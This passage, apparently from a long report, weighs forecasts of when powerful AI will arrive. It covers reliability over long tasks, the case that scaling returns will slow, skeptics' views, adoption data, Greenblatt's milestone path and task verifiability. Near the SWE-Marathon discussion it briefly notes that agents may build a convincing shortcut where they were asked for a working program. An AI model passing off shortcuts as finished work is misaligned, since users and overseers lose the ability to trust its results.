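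Patel moved his date forward but didn't change his mind about the editor. He now thinks that AI research, like mathematics, gives quick and reliable feedback, so AI could take it over while remaining worse than people at most jobs. Automated researchers might make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and that progress would include the ability to learn on the job. Erdil gives such a feedback loop only a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. A forecaster who sides with Erdil still has good reason to wait for an AI that can learn Patel's editing job.

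### Reliability over long tasks

Karpathy's estimate also reflected his experience at Tesla. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025) summarizes his point about the large gap between a demonstration and a product. A car can drive perfectly for an hour in front of journalists and still be far too dangerous to sell.

Long office tasks raise a similar problem. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the job, its chance of completing a 100-step task is about 37% (0.99^100).

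| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each row down the table requires removing nine-tenths of the remaining failures, and may take as much effort as the row before. Developers fix the common failures early. The rest are rarer and have less in common, so a single fix removes fewer of them. They are also harder to find. At 99% reliability per step, developers see about ten failures in 1,000 steps, but at 99.9% they need 10,000 steps to see as many.

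But equal effort for each row would still produce exponential growth, since every row allows tasks ten times as long. METR's chart shows growth of that kind, so the argument can't show by itself that progress will slow, but it does show that employers may have to wait longer than the chart suggests. Task length grows tenfold in about 13 months if it doubles every four months, and in about 23 months if it doubles every seven. An employer who needs two more rows of reliability after AI first succeeds at a job half the time would wait another two to four years, which would move a date of 2028 to the early 2030s.

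The usual reply is that agents can notice and repair their mistakes. An agent that catches nine errors in ten cuts its effective failure rate from 1% to 0.1% per step and finishes 100 steps 90% of the time. If it catches only half, it finishes 61% of the time.

OpenAI's figures from its own research give this reply some support. If agents never corrected their errors, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. Agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, so they would be expected to succeed on about 21% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, but they succeeded on 35%. Agents correcting their own errors may explain part of the difference, although staff may also give AI the easier long tasks.

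The Riemann proof is a much stronger example. At one mistake per million lines, an unchecked proof of 17.4 million lines would contain about 17 mistakes. Lean rejects a faulty step immediately, so the agent can try again. No similar check catches a badly judged cut in an interview before Patel or his audience sees it.

Ordinary work mixes both kinds of error, and measurements of how well AI handles it are still crude. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes some of the best attempts to measure this, including simulated vending machines, an "AI Village" whose agents organize live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It ranks the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

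Amodei accepts part of the objection. He told Patel that unreliable computer use was one of the things holding back deployment. Scores on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months. An agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks would complete five in a row only 17% of the time.

### Ord's case that returns will slow

These projections assume that task lengths keep doubling at a steady rate, which Ord doubts. In a February question session about his essays on AI and compute, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he predicted only a little slowing in 2026 but "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

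His argument covers each way companies use more compute. He told 80,000 Hours that in pretraining, halving a model's remaining prediction error takes about a million times as much compute. Companies have done that once, and doing it again would take another millionfold increase.

Ord thinks the easy gains from scaling RL are running out too. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute and RL uses 10. A tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 110 to 200, but the next raises it to 1,100. In February, Ord thought RL had roughly one tenfold increase left before it matched pretraining, and that companies already had enough compute for one more. After that, RL can grow only as fast as the total compute budget.

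Companies can also let a model think longer before it answers, but the user pays for the extra computing every time. Ord noted that METR's time horizons might keep rising partly because models are thinking longer, since the test takes little account of cost. He added that RL improves only abilities that AI companies care about and can score automatically, so benchmarks are now a less accurate guide to a model's other abilities. *Slowdown After 2028* argues separately that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029.

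*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* gives the most direct answer. AI companies have already twice found a new way to scale when an old one weakened, and they may do so again. Even if they don't, better algorithms multiply effective compute by about three each year and better hardware by 1.4. Together they multiply it by 4.2 a year, or tenfold every 19 months, without any rise in spending as a share of the economy. If each tenfold increase brings roughly the same gain, as Amodei claims for RL, progress would continue at a slower but still considerable pace.

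In March 2025, Todd argued that pretraining, RL, longer thinking and better software around agents would all keep improving AI through 2028. His *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reported in October that all four had done so thus far, and that progress had been faster than he forecast. This is only weak evidence against Ord's view, since he expected most of the slowing to start in 2027.

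Falling returns and faster progress can occur together. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* cites work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had sped up while each unit of progress required more research spending. Ord's slowdown will come when money, chips and AI's help with research no longer grow fast enough to offset that rising cost.

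### What would move this forecast closer

An AI that improved over months with one employer would be evidence against the continual-learning argument. Patel could test this by giving a model and a new editor the same feedback for six months, then judging their work without knowing which was which. If the model kept pace without its developer retraining it, the main reason for expecting human-level AI only in the 2030s would be gone. The equivalent test for reliability would be whether an AI manager could run a real shop for several months without anyone having to rescue it.

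Ord's prediction can be tested in 2027. If models improve as much that year as in 2026, after RL has become a large part of training budgets, people who share his view should shorten their timelines.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, proposes that planners also revise their longer timelines if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic says Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task may be a looser standard than substantially automating it, but if that share keeps growing at the same rate, AI could meet RAND's second condition well before any model can edit Patel's videos.

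## The case for decades, or for a different kind of change

Some skeptics, including Yann LeCun, Rich Sutton and Gary Marcus, argue that today's language models will never become powerful AI, however much computing power companies add. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI's eventual effect to that of the Industrial Revolution, but they expect it to take decades because companies and institutions adapt slowly. That could be true even if language models keep improving as fast as Amodei expects.

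### LeCun on the physical world

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on neural networks. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to found the company AMI Labs because he considers language models a dead end. In October he called Amodei "deluded", according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

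His argument starts with how language models predict the next token. Text follows fairly regular patterns, so a model can give every possible next token a sensible probability. According to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he told a Seoul meeting that this works well for predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, but that most information in the real world is much less predictable. A program that tried to predict every detail of the next second of a street video would have to guess how each leaf moves.

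AMI Labs is therefore building "world models", which take a situation and a possible action and predict the result. To carry a full cup across a room, a robot would simulate several sequences of movements with its world model, reject those that end in a spill, make the first movement of the best sequence, and plan again. LeCun's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, predicts a compressed description of what comes next, which might include the position of the cup but leaves out details that nobody could forecast.

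He also compares the amounts of data that models and children take in. *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*, a Vietnamese article in Kiến Thức, reports that a large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes, and that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, the child has received about 115 terabytes, which LeCun puts at roughly 100. But the child's data is very repetitive, because one second of vision looks much like the next. The comparison also weakens the common complaint that models need far more data than people, since a child may take in more bytes even though models read many more words than anyone could.

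LeCun's predictions about what models could learn from text have done badly. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so a model trained on text would never learn it, however large it grew. Chatbots were getting such questions right within about a year. In 2023 he argued that a model writing one token at a time was bound to drift off course, because each token carried some chance of error and the errors compounded. Models turned out to be able to notice their mistakes and go back.

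LeCun has been right about the physical world so far. No robot can do the physical tasks a ten-year-old can do without being trained, and no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. Amodei's definition requires only the ability to operate existing machines through a computer and doesn't require a body, so his forecast could be correct even if LeCun is right about robots. The two disagree about work such as laboratory biology, where choosing a good experiment means predicting how a physical system will behave.

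### Sutton on learning from experience

Amodei told Patel that his "big blob of compute" theory was basically the same as *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton's 2019 essay. Sutton argued that general methods that can use ever more computing power keep beating methods with human knowledge built in. But he doesn't think language models are that kind of method. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he described them as systems that learn what people would write, and he expected them to lose eventually to systems that gather their own data by acting in the world.

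Sutton thinks an intelligent system needs a goal and a way to tell whether it is getting closer to it. An animal tries things, sees what happens, and adjusts its behavior throughout its life. A language model in pretraining predicts text, and its predictions don't affect anything around it. After release, it usually stops learning, even if its advice causes a customer's payroll run to fail.

That last criticism still applies to the models of late 2026. Sutton also doubted that imitating people gave a system a useful start for learning from experience, but the evidence is against him. Language models first learn from human text and then learn from experience through RL, and models trained this way produced the mathematical results of 2026.

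Sutton had distinguished mathematics from other subjects in the interview, saying that working out the consequences of assumptions is closer to planning than to learning how the world behaves. A better test of his view would be a job in which an agent has to learn from events that nobody has written down, such as running a new shop. An agent that started out worse than an experienced manager and became better by learning from its own mistakes would have the ability that Sutton says language models lack.

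### Marcus on reliability and generalization

Marcus argues that neural networks do well on cases close to their training examples and behave erratically on others. He therefore expected larger models to go on inventing facts and failing unpredictably, and he wanted developers to combine them with symbolic systems, programs that follow explicit rules. In March 2022 he published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Two months later, in an open letter to Elon Musk, he listed five things that AI would be unable to do in 2029:

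- watch a film and explain accurately who the characters are and what they want;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it;
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's instructions;
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus said he would lose if AI managed three of the five tasks. AI has nearly managed the mathematical task, since it now writes machine-checked proofs of new results. The cooking task still seems beyond it. The film and novel tasks are hard to judge because he set no pass mark for either.

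Programming is still an unsolved task for AI. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a set of coding sessions that open-source developers agreed to log. Only 44% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the developers' saved work. Agent code that people accepted with little or no review introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. The developers were volunteers, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

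AI kept improving after 2022, contrary to what the title of Marcus's essay implied. Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, recalls that models in 2023 couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and that by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

On reliability, Marcus has a much stronger case. Narayanan described his team's measurements in a July keynote, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). The team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here covers four things:

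- whether an agent gives the same result each time;
- whether it copes with small changes in its surroundings;
- whether it can tell when it has failed;
- whether its failures are recoverable.

An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same seven tasks in ten, so a company can give it those seven. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan found that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined could distinguish these two cases.

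Marcus can also point out that the great proofs of 2026 relied on Lean, a rule-following program of the kind he recommended. He may deserve some credit for that, but it doesn't help his case against the forecast, because a language model and a proof checker that together outperformed Nobel Prize winners would still count as powerful AI.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in a sense that includes electricity and the internet, so the word doesn't mean minor. They use it to reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species that could soon act on its own as a superintelligence. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that normal doesn't mean predictable either.

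They divide the path from a new method to its economic effects into four stages, which Narayanan's keynote illustrates with software:

1. **Methods.** Language models get better at writing code.
2. **Products.** Companies build coding agents that let programmers use that ability.
3. **Early adoption.** Programmers learn how to work with the agents. Many began by accepting whatever the agent produced, and have since learned to supervise it.
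4. **Adaptation.** Companies reorganize themselves around the technology. Firms might stop buying standard programs, for example, and have AI write their own.

Narayanan thinks the fourth stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software. He cites the electrification of factories as a precedent. A steam engine used to drive every machine in the building through belts and gears. Owners who just replaced steam with electric power gained little. The big gains came about 40 years later, after owners realized they could take power to any spot on the floor and rearrange the machines around an assembly line. This also required new ways of hiring and training workers, and new labor laws.

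Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for mistakes. AI has greatly reduced the time it takes to write code. A 2019 review they cite found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study, and Narayanan takes about a third as typical.

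That share limits the gain, a principle known as Amdahl's law. If AI does a fraction f of the work s times as fast, total output rises by a factor of 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s). Making a third of the work eight times as fast raises output by 41%, and even instant coding would raise it by only 50%.

Amodei accepts Amdahl's law but expects AI to take over the remaining work too. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that as AI takes over some decisions, competition shifts to the ones left to people. They add that society can choose to keep people accountable through law and professional rules. This second point would hold even if powerful AI existed, because society could still require a person to approve a bridge design even if a machine could do it.

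Narayanan's most recent statement is a September reply to Anthropic's figures on how much of its AI research Claude "leads". He expects no sudden change even if that share approaches 100%. He noted that many teams already have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but necessary.

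He says the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, such as AI that builds better AI without people. Even then, he argues, progress in medicine would have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

In the July keynote, Narayanan also hypothesized that AI was not close to human creativity, especially the kind that connects unrelated fields. The Riemann proof followed within months, but it doesn't clearly refute him, since Patel attributes much of AI's mathematical progress to persistence and "low-hanging fruit". Narayanan's economic argument doesn't depend on the creativity hypothesis.

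### Adoption and output in 2025 and 2026

The best figures on AI adoption in the United States come from the Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported the survey's results in August 2026. The consulting firm McKinsey published its own survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, the same month.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses using AI (Census Bureau) | 18% | 22%, eight months later |
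| Firms with over $1 billion in revenue that are scaling up AI agents (McKinsey) | 27% in 2025 | 40% in 2026 |
| Respondents reporting any effect of AI on profit before interest and taxes (McKinsey) | 39% in 2025 | 37% in 2026 |

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a rise to 22% in under four years is not slow compared with factory electrification, but it is slow compared with the growth in AI capabilities. The length of task that AI can handle at least doubled during the same eight months, even at the slower of METR's estimated rates. The Census figure also weights a corner shop the same as a bank, and it may count a business that uses AI once a fortnight the same as one that depends on it.

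McKinsey's figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. More large firms are using agents widely, but the share of companies seeing an effect on profit has not grown. Profit is an imperfect measure, since competition may lead companies to pass savings on to customers.

Software offers the most direct test. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to a September summary from MIT Sloan. Narayanan and Kapoor cite apparently the same research, which covered 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They report an eightfold increase in lines of code and the same 30% increase in releases. If a third of the work becomes eight times faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 41%, which is fairly close to that 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor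 cited the research in June, so it can't reflect the strongest models released since then.

The job market shows a small effect from AI. Federal Reserve economists, whom Narayanan and Kapoor also cite, found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. New York State has asked companies since March 2025 whether AI contributed to mass layoffs. By late May 2026, only one had said yes, covering 46 of roughly 25,000 workers. Companies report this themselves and may have reasons not to disclose AI's role.

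### Patel's objection to diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of an existing capability through the economy. In his interview with Amodei, Patel called it "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do something. He argued that an AI worker should be much easier to hire than a person. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes and share what it learned with every other copy. A company could also avoid the risk of a bad hire by ordering more copies of a model it had already tested. Companies hire people despite these difficulties, and pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages. Patel concluded that they would quickly hire AI workers if those workers could do the job.

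Amodei replied that AI was spreading much faster than earlier technologies, "but not infinitely fast". His example was Claude Code, which a programmer can install easily. Individuals and start-ups adopt it many months before a large food company does, because the company's legal and security departments have to approve it and its executives have to justify spending perhaps $50 million and plan how 3,000 developers will use it. He did not claim that only adoption was missing, and told Patel, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI."

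Patel's comparison with hiring works best for an AI that can do a whole job. Today's models do parts of jobs, so a company has to redesign the work around them, as factory owners did with electricity. Delays by legal departments and executives can't explain the GitHub results, because those developers had already adopted the agents. Their releases were held back either by something the AI still couldn't do or by the time people needed to decide, check and take responsibility.

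Patel also asked Amodei about a study in which experienced developers working on code they knew well were about 20% less productive with AI, though they felt more productive. Amodei answered that the gains inside Anthropic were "really unambiguous". The study used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones, but it's a good reason to distrust anyone's impression of their own productivity, including Anthropic's.

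### Why slow adoption is compatible with the forecast

Sarma and colleagues at RAND distinguish among forecasts of technical capability, deployment, and social transformation. Amodei's even odds within one to three years apply only to capability. If a country of geniuses began running in February 2028, and the Census figure kept rising by half a percentage point a month until then, only about 31% of American businesses would be using any AI at that point. If trials still took 10 to 15 years, a cancer drug that the system designed on its first day would finish them between 2038 and 2043. Amodei's forecast would be correct even though most people would have noticed little change.

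Powerful AI would probably shorten some of these delays. Amodei gives the example of a company that has to rewrite an old program before it can use AI. He says a current model could do the rewriting, but somebody has to tell it to. A system that met his definition could find the problem and ask permission to fix it. It couldn't speed up a clinical trial or a change in the law nearly as much.

Slow adoption is still some evidence about capability, but how much depends on who is adopting. A hospital that doesn't use AI may be waiting for a regulator. A developer who works alone, has AI write all her code, and releases only a little more software than before is better evidence that the AI is missing something. But she is using today's models, not the future system Amodei is forecasting.

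Adoption will be a better test once a company claims to have powerful AI. If employers still preferred people for ordinary remote work a year or two later, then by Patel's argument, the claim was probably false. Revenue would be a slower test. Amodei allows up to five years between the arrival of powerful AI and trillions of dollars in revenue, so low revenue alone couldn't disprove his forecast before about 2034.

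## What would have to be true by the forecast dates

For Amodei's forecast to come true, at least six conditions must hold by the time its window closes in February 2029. Fast adoption is not one of them. Each condition is easier to debate with a test attached.

### Six conditions and a test for each

- The capability trend has to hold. By early 2028, AI agents would have to finish projects that take a skilled person a month, at least half the time. The best models can now finish about a week's work, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites The Information's report on METR's November update.
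- Skill has to carry over to work that is hard to check. Specialists who didn't know who had done the work would have to rate an AI's research plan or legal strategy as highly as a top expert's. METR's staff have yet to find an AI-designed evaluation useful.
- Models have to learn on the job or manage without it. Given the same six months of feedback as a new employee, an AI would have to be at least as useful at the end. Patel's video editing still fails this test.
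- AI has to speed up AI research, or companies have to keep adding compute and data quickly enough without that help. Scores on hard tests would have to rise as much in 2027 and 2028 as they did in 2026. METR saw nothing likely to block progress at Anthropic for the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).
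- Companies need enough computing power to run millions of copies. A copy that works around the clock at ten times human speed does as much in a week as 42 people working 40 hours each, so a million copies would match 42 million people.
- Nothing can interrupt the work for long. A deliberate pause, a war over Taiwan or a serious accident could each cost a year or more.

Some of the conditions matter more than others. If a company could run only 200,000 copies, the forecast would technically fail, but most people would still think Amodei had been right.

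### Multiplying the conditions

Suppose each condition has an 80% chance of holding by February 2029 and none of them affects the others. The chance that all six hold is 0.8 multiplied by itself six times (0.8^6), or 26%. The result is very sensitive to the starting number:

| Chance of each condition | 63% | 70% | 80% | 89% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of all six | 6% | 12% | 26% | 50% | 74% |

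To reach Amodei's even odds, each condition needs a probability of about 89%. Few people can tell an 80% belief from an 89% one, yet using 89% nearly doubles the result. The result also depends on how many conditions are listed. If someone split the last condition into no pause, no war and no accident, and gave each 80% out of habit, the eight conditions would give a 17% chance.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the conditions are independent, and these mostly aren't. Suppose there is a 75% chance that Amodei is right that large models will keep improving with scale. If he is right, each condition has a 95% chance of holding, and if he is wrong, each has a 35% chance. Each condition still has an 80% chance on its own, but the chance that all six hold is now 55%.

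Dependence between the conditions can also lower the estimate, because governments and companies are more likely to pause AI development when AI is improving quickly. If rapid progress brought a 40% chance of a long interruption instead of 5%, the 55% estimate would fall to 35%. A forecaster can allow for both effects by judging how likely each condition is if the earlier ones hold.

There may also be more than one way to meet a condition. If researchers have a 50% chance of solving continual learning in time, and long contexts have an independent 50% chance of making it unnecessary, the learning condition has a 75% chance of being met.

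A bigger shortcut is to automate AI research. Patel thinks that automated researchers could supply the abilities that models lack. Suppose there is a 15% chance that this happens in time, whether or not the first four conditions hold. Those four have a 41% chance of all holding, so the chance that at least one route works is 50%. Both routes still need computing power and no interruption, which together have a 64% chance. The overall chance therefore rises from 26% to 32%.

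### Greenblatt's path to March 2027

In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's critique, made the forecast more concrete. He supposed a company finished training powerful AI at the start of March 2027, in line with Anthropic's "we expect" statement, and worked backward to what AI would have to be doing at each earlier date.

He started from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, which he judged to have powerful AI appearing around September 2027. He estimated that real AI in October 2025 was about where the scenario had put it in June 2025, which left 27 months of the scenario to fit into 17 months of real time. He therefore shortened every remaining step to about 60% of its length.

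Most of his milestones describe engineering tasks picked at random from the work of an AI company. He measured a task's length by how long a capable engineer would take without special knowledge of it. He guessed that AI's time horizon on such tasks was about half of what METR measured on its own tasks, or about 1.5 hours in October 2025. He also estimated how much AI sped up research engineers. A twofold speedup means that AI is as valuable to the company as having its engineers do everything twice as fast, including meetings.

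On this path, AI in June 2026 would usually be able to write efficient, production-ready software for running a large language model on Amazon's Trainium chips. By September, it could do the job of a junior research engineer with a little management. It would take over all research engineering by December and all AI research by February 2027, and powerful AI would follow within weeks.

Greenblatt expected progress to be three to four times slower than on the path. He thought AI in December 2026 would be roughly where the path put it in March 2026, and he gave powerful AI by early 2027 a 6% chance. On METR's trend, the horizon would reach only 16 hours by the end of 2026. He also expected AI to take a long time to acquire the last few skills an engineer needs, and thought powerful AI might come one to four years after fully automated engineering. Even if AI had met the path's milestones through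 June 2026, he would have raised his 6% only to about 15%.

He would call the forecast clearly false if AI still obviously failed his tests for powerful AI at the start of July 2027. He thought the automation of AI research was the easiest test to judge, at least for people inside the companies. A company might keep its best model to itself, but he expected strong public evidence soon afterward.

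### The milestones against the results of 2026

Two measurements are relevant to the task milestones: METR's time horizon, halved according to Greenblatt's rule, and OpenAI's record of how often its agents complete the company's own research tasks. The second is closer to what Greenblatt had in mind.

The hours and days in the table are the lengths of tasks that AI completes 50% of the time. Greenblatt's expected hours for March, June and September assume a constant doubling time between 1.5 hours in October 2025 and eight hours in December 2026.

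| Date | Required for March 2027 | Expected by Greenblatt | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | One day; engineers 1.8 times as fast | About 3 hours | METR, halved: at least 8 hours. OpenAI: under 2 hours |
| June 2026 | Two weeks; engineers almost 3 times as fast | About 4 hours | Not met by October on either measure |
| September 2026 | Many months; engineers 5 times as fast | About 6 hours | METR, halved: about 20 hours. OpenAI: about 2.5 hours in October |
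| October or November 2026 | AI usually completes huge, easily checked software projects from scratch | Such projects lasting about 8 working days | Partly met: a month or more, already in March |
| December 2026 | AI does all research engineering | Nearly one day; engineers 1.75 times as fast | Not met as of early December |

The March milestone was met or badly missed, depending on the measure. Claude Mythos Preview reached 16 hours on METR's measure about nine months before Greenblatt expected any model to. OpenAI's figures are more direct, but they describe one company's agents, and its staff may give them different kinds of work as the models improve. The truth is probably somewhere in between.

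From June onward, AI fell short on both measures. In October, OpenAI's agents still usually failed at the kind of work in Greenblatt's Trainium example, which AI was supposed to be able to do by June.

Engineers' speed is harder to check. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This rough figure is close to Greenblatt's 1.75 and far below the fivefold speedup forecast for September.

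Evidence from Anthropic is more favorable to the path. METR attributed roughly 80% of the twofold speedup there to AI, though its estimate covers well-defined tasks, which may exaggerate the gain. Greenblatt had thought that even a tenfold speedup of engineers might make AI progress only about 70% faster. He had expected an overall speedup of just 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

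AI came closest to the path on huge software projects. In early 2026, Greenblatt had AI work almost by itself on two projects that would each take people three to 30 years of labor. On each, it did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work, although the code was poor and he sometimes had to tell it to keep going. But agents still struggle to keep a large project on track, according to *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, 2026), a talk about a test with jobs such as building the messaging program Slack from scratch. It can also be hard to tell whether they have built a working program or found a convincing shortcut.

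The December milestone is out of reach. OpenAI's researchers said people had come up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some pretraining specialists had developed ideas with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with important suggestions.

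### Greenblatt's reassessment

In April 2026, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 to a little under 30%, from about 15% only a few months earlier. He gave the new estimate in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering).

His main mistake concerned software that takes little effort or money to check and needs few new ideas. He had expected AI's horizon on such work to be about four times METR's figure, and now thought it was about 20 times. An agent can write its own tests, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat this for days, so a bad early decision rarely ruins the project. Once an agent can recover from almost any mistake, each doubling of task length becomes easier than the last. Greenblatt had considered this acceleration unlikely to arrive in time for the path,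 but by April he believed it was well under way for easily checked software.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR forecaster also describes guessing too low. She set her median forecast for the end of 2026 at 24 hours on METR's tasks, and within weeks she considered her forecasts much too conservative.

Other evidence kept Greenblatt from moving further. He found that AI had poor judgment in many fields and that its judgment was improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out tasks. When he had it attempt a difficult AI research project with easily measured progress, it achieved between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of work. It chose weak ideas and spent most of its time on small adjustments. In late November, thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* described GPT-6.2 Astra as similarly uneven, able to solve extremely hard problems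 but prone to trouble working out what the user wants.

Greenblatt's new median date for AI contributing more than people to AI research was early 2031. His median date for AI that beats the top experts at remote work, which is close to powerful AI, was about three and a half years later. His median for the wait between the two was shorter, about 1.75 years, because medians don't add up when some outcomes take very long.

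For example, suppose two consecutive steps each have a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each is one year, and adding the medians gives two years. But both steps take one year only 36% of the time, so the median for the pair is 11 years. A forecaster who adds up typical times for each milestone will usually get a date that is too early.

### Objections to the exercise

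Anthropic never endorsed these milestones. The company had published almost no predictions for the period before powerful AI, so Greenblatt had to guess what it expected. He also assumed fairly smooth progress. Someone who expected a sudden breakthrough in late 2026 could have seen every milestone missed without changing their mind, although Greenblatt thought breakthroughs large enough to break the trend came only about once a decade.

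AI also didn't acquire abilities in the order he laid out. In March it was doing months' worth of easily checked programming while failing at most half-day research tasks, so one late milestone doesn't necessarily mean the later ones will be late too. A missed milestone should count for less if AI was likely to skip that step.

Suppose that in late 2025 someone gave Anthropic's forecast a 50% chance of being right. They thought the September milestone had an 80% chance of arriving on time if the forecast was on course, and a 2% chance if it was wrong. If the milestone was missed, their 50% should fall to 17%. Someone who also started at 50% but thought AI had a 50% chance of skipping that step would go down only to 34%.

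Companies may also have more capable models than public results show. METR estimated Anthropic's speedup at 1.9 times when it included the company's unreleased models, compared with the 1.7 that Anthropic had published. A lag of a few months in public results could explain a small shortfall, but not the gap between 20 hours and many months.

### The same path with Amodei's later dates

Amodei's current window closes in February 2028 or February 2029, so the March 2027 path no longer tests his forecast. The exercise still works with new dates. December 2026 looks roughly like the path's March 2026, with METR's halved figure above one day and OpenAI's below it. The path allowed 12 months from that point to powerful AI. Amodei's forecast allows 14 or 26, and stretching the remaining steps evenly gives a new schedule:

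| Milestone | For powerful AI in February 2028 | For powerful AI in February 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes half of two-week tasks | March 2027 | June 2027 |
| AI completes half of tasks lasting many months | July 2027 | January 2028 |
| AI does all research engineering | October 2027 | July 2028 |
| AI does all AI research | December 2027 | November 2028 |

OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 falls between the two dates in the last row. Greenblatt originally expected progress three to four times slower than the path, which would put powerful AI between December 2029 and December 2030.

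METR's latest doubling time is about 3.6 months, according to Faisal. If "many months" means three, or about 500 hours, then at that rate AI would go from the halved METR figure of 20 hours to tasks of that length by around January 2028, just in time for the later schedule. Starting from OpenAI's 2.5 hours, it would take until about January 2029, a year too late. The difference would show up sooner on two-week tasks, which AI would reach in about April 2027 on METR's figure and about April 2028 on OpenAI's.

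## Tasks that can be checked and tasks that cannot

AI has improved fastest where a program can grade an answer immediately, as in mathematics and much of programming. Amodei's forecast also requires AI to excel at work that is slow, expensive or impossible to grade. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 greatly strengthened the evidence on checkable work, but the evidence on work that is hard to check is thinner and less encouraging.

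### Why checking speeds up learning

Reinforcement learning requires many attempts at a task and a score for each one. A program that takes one second to score an attempt can score a million in about 17 minutes if it runs on 1,000 computers. An expert who spent half an hour on each would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years.

Being able to score answers easily matters most when the model rarely succeeds. A model that solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts will produce about 100 solutions in a million attempts, but it can learn from them only if something identifies them.

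The scores also have to be accurate. Random errors average out over enough scores, though doubling the noise quadruples the number needed. Collecting more scores doesn't remove systematic errors. If graders always prefer longer essays, training produces longer essays, and more training makes them longer still.

The AI researcher Jason Wei turned this into a rule he calls "verifier's law", under which the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

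- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- The checker can handle many solutions at the same time.
- The score closely tracks the solution's real quality.
- The score ranks solutions from worse to better. Where it only marks them right or wrong, averaging over many examples gives a similar result.

Andrej Karpathy reached a similar view by asking how far an AI can "practice" a task. In a November 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes, he wrote that the model must be able to start over, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each.

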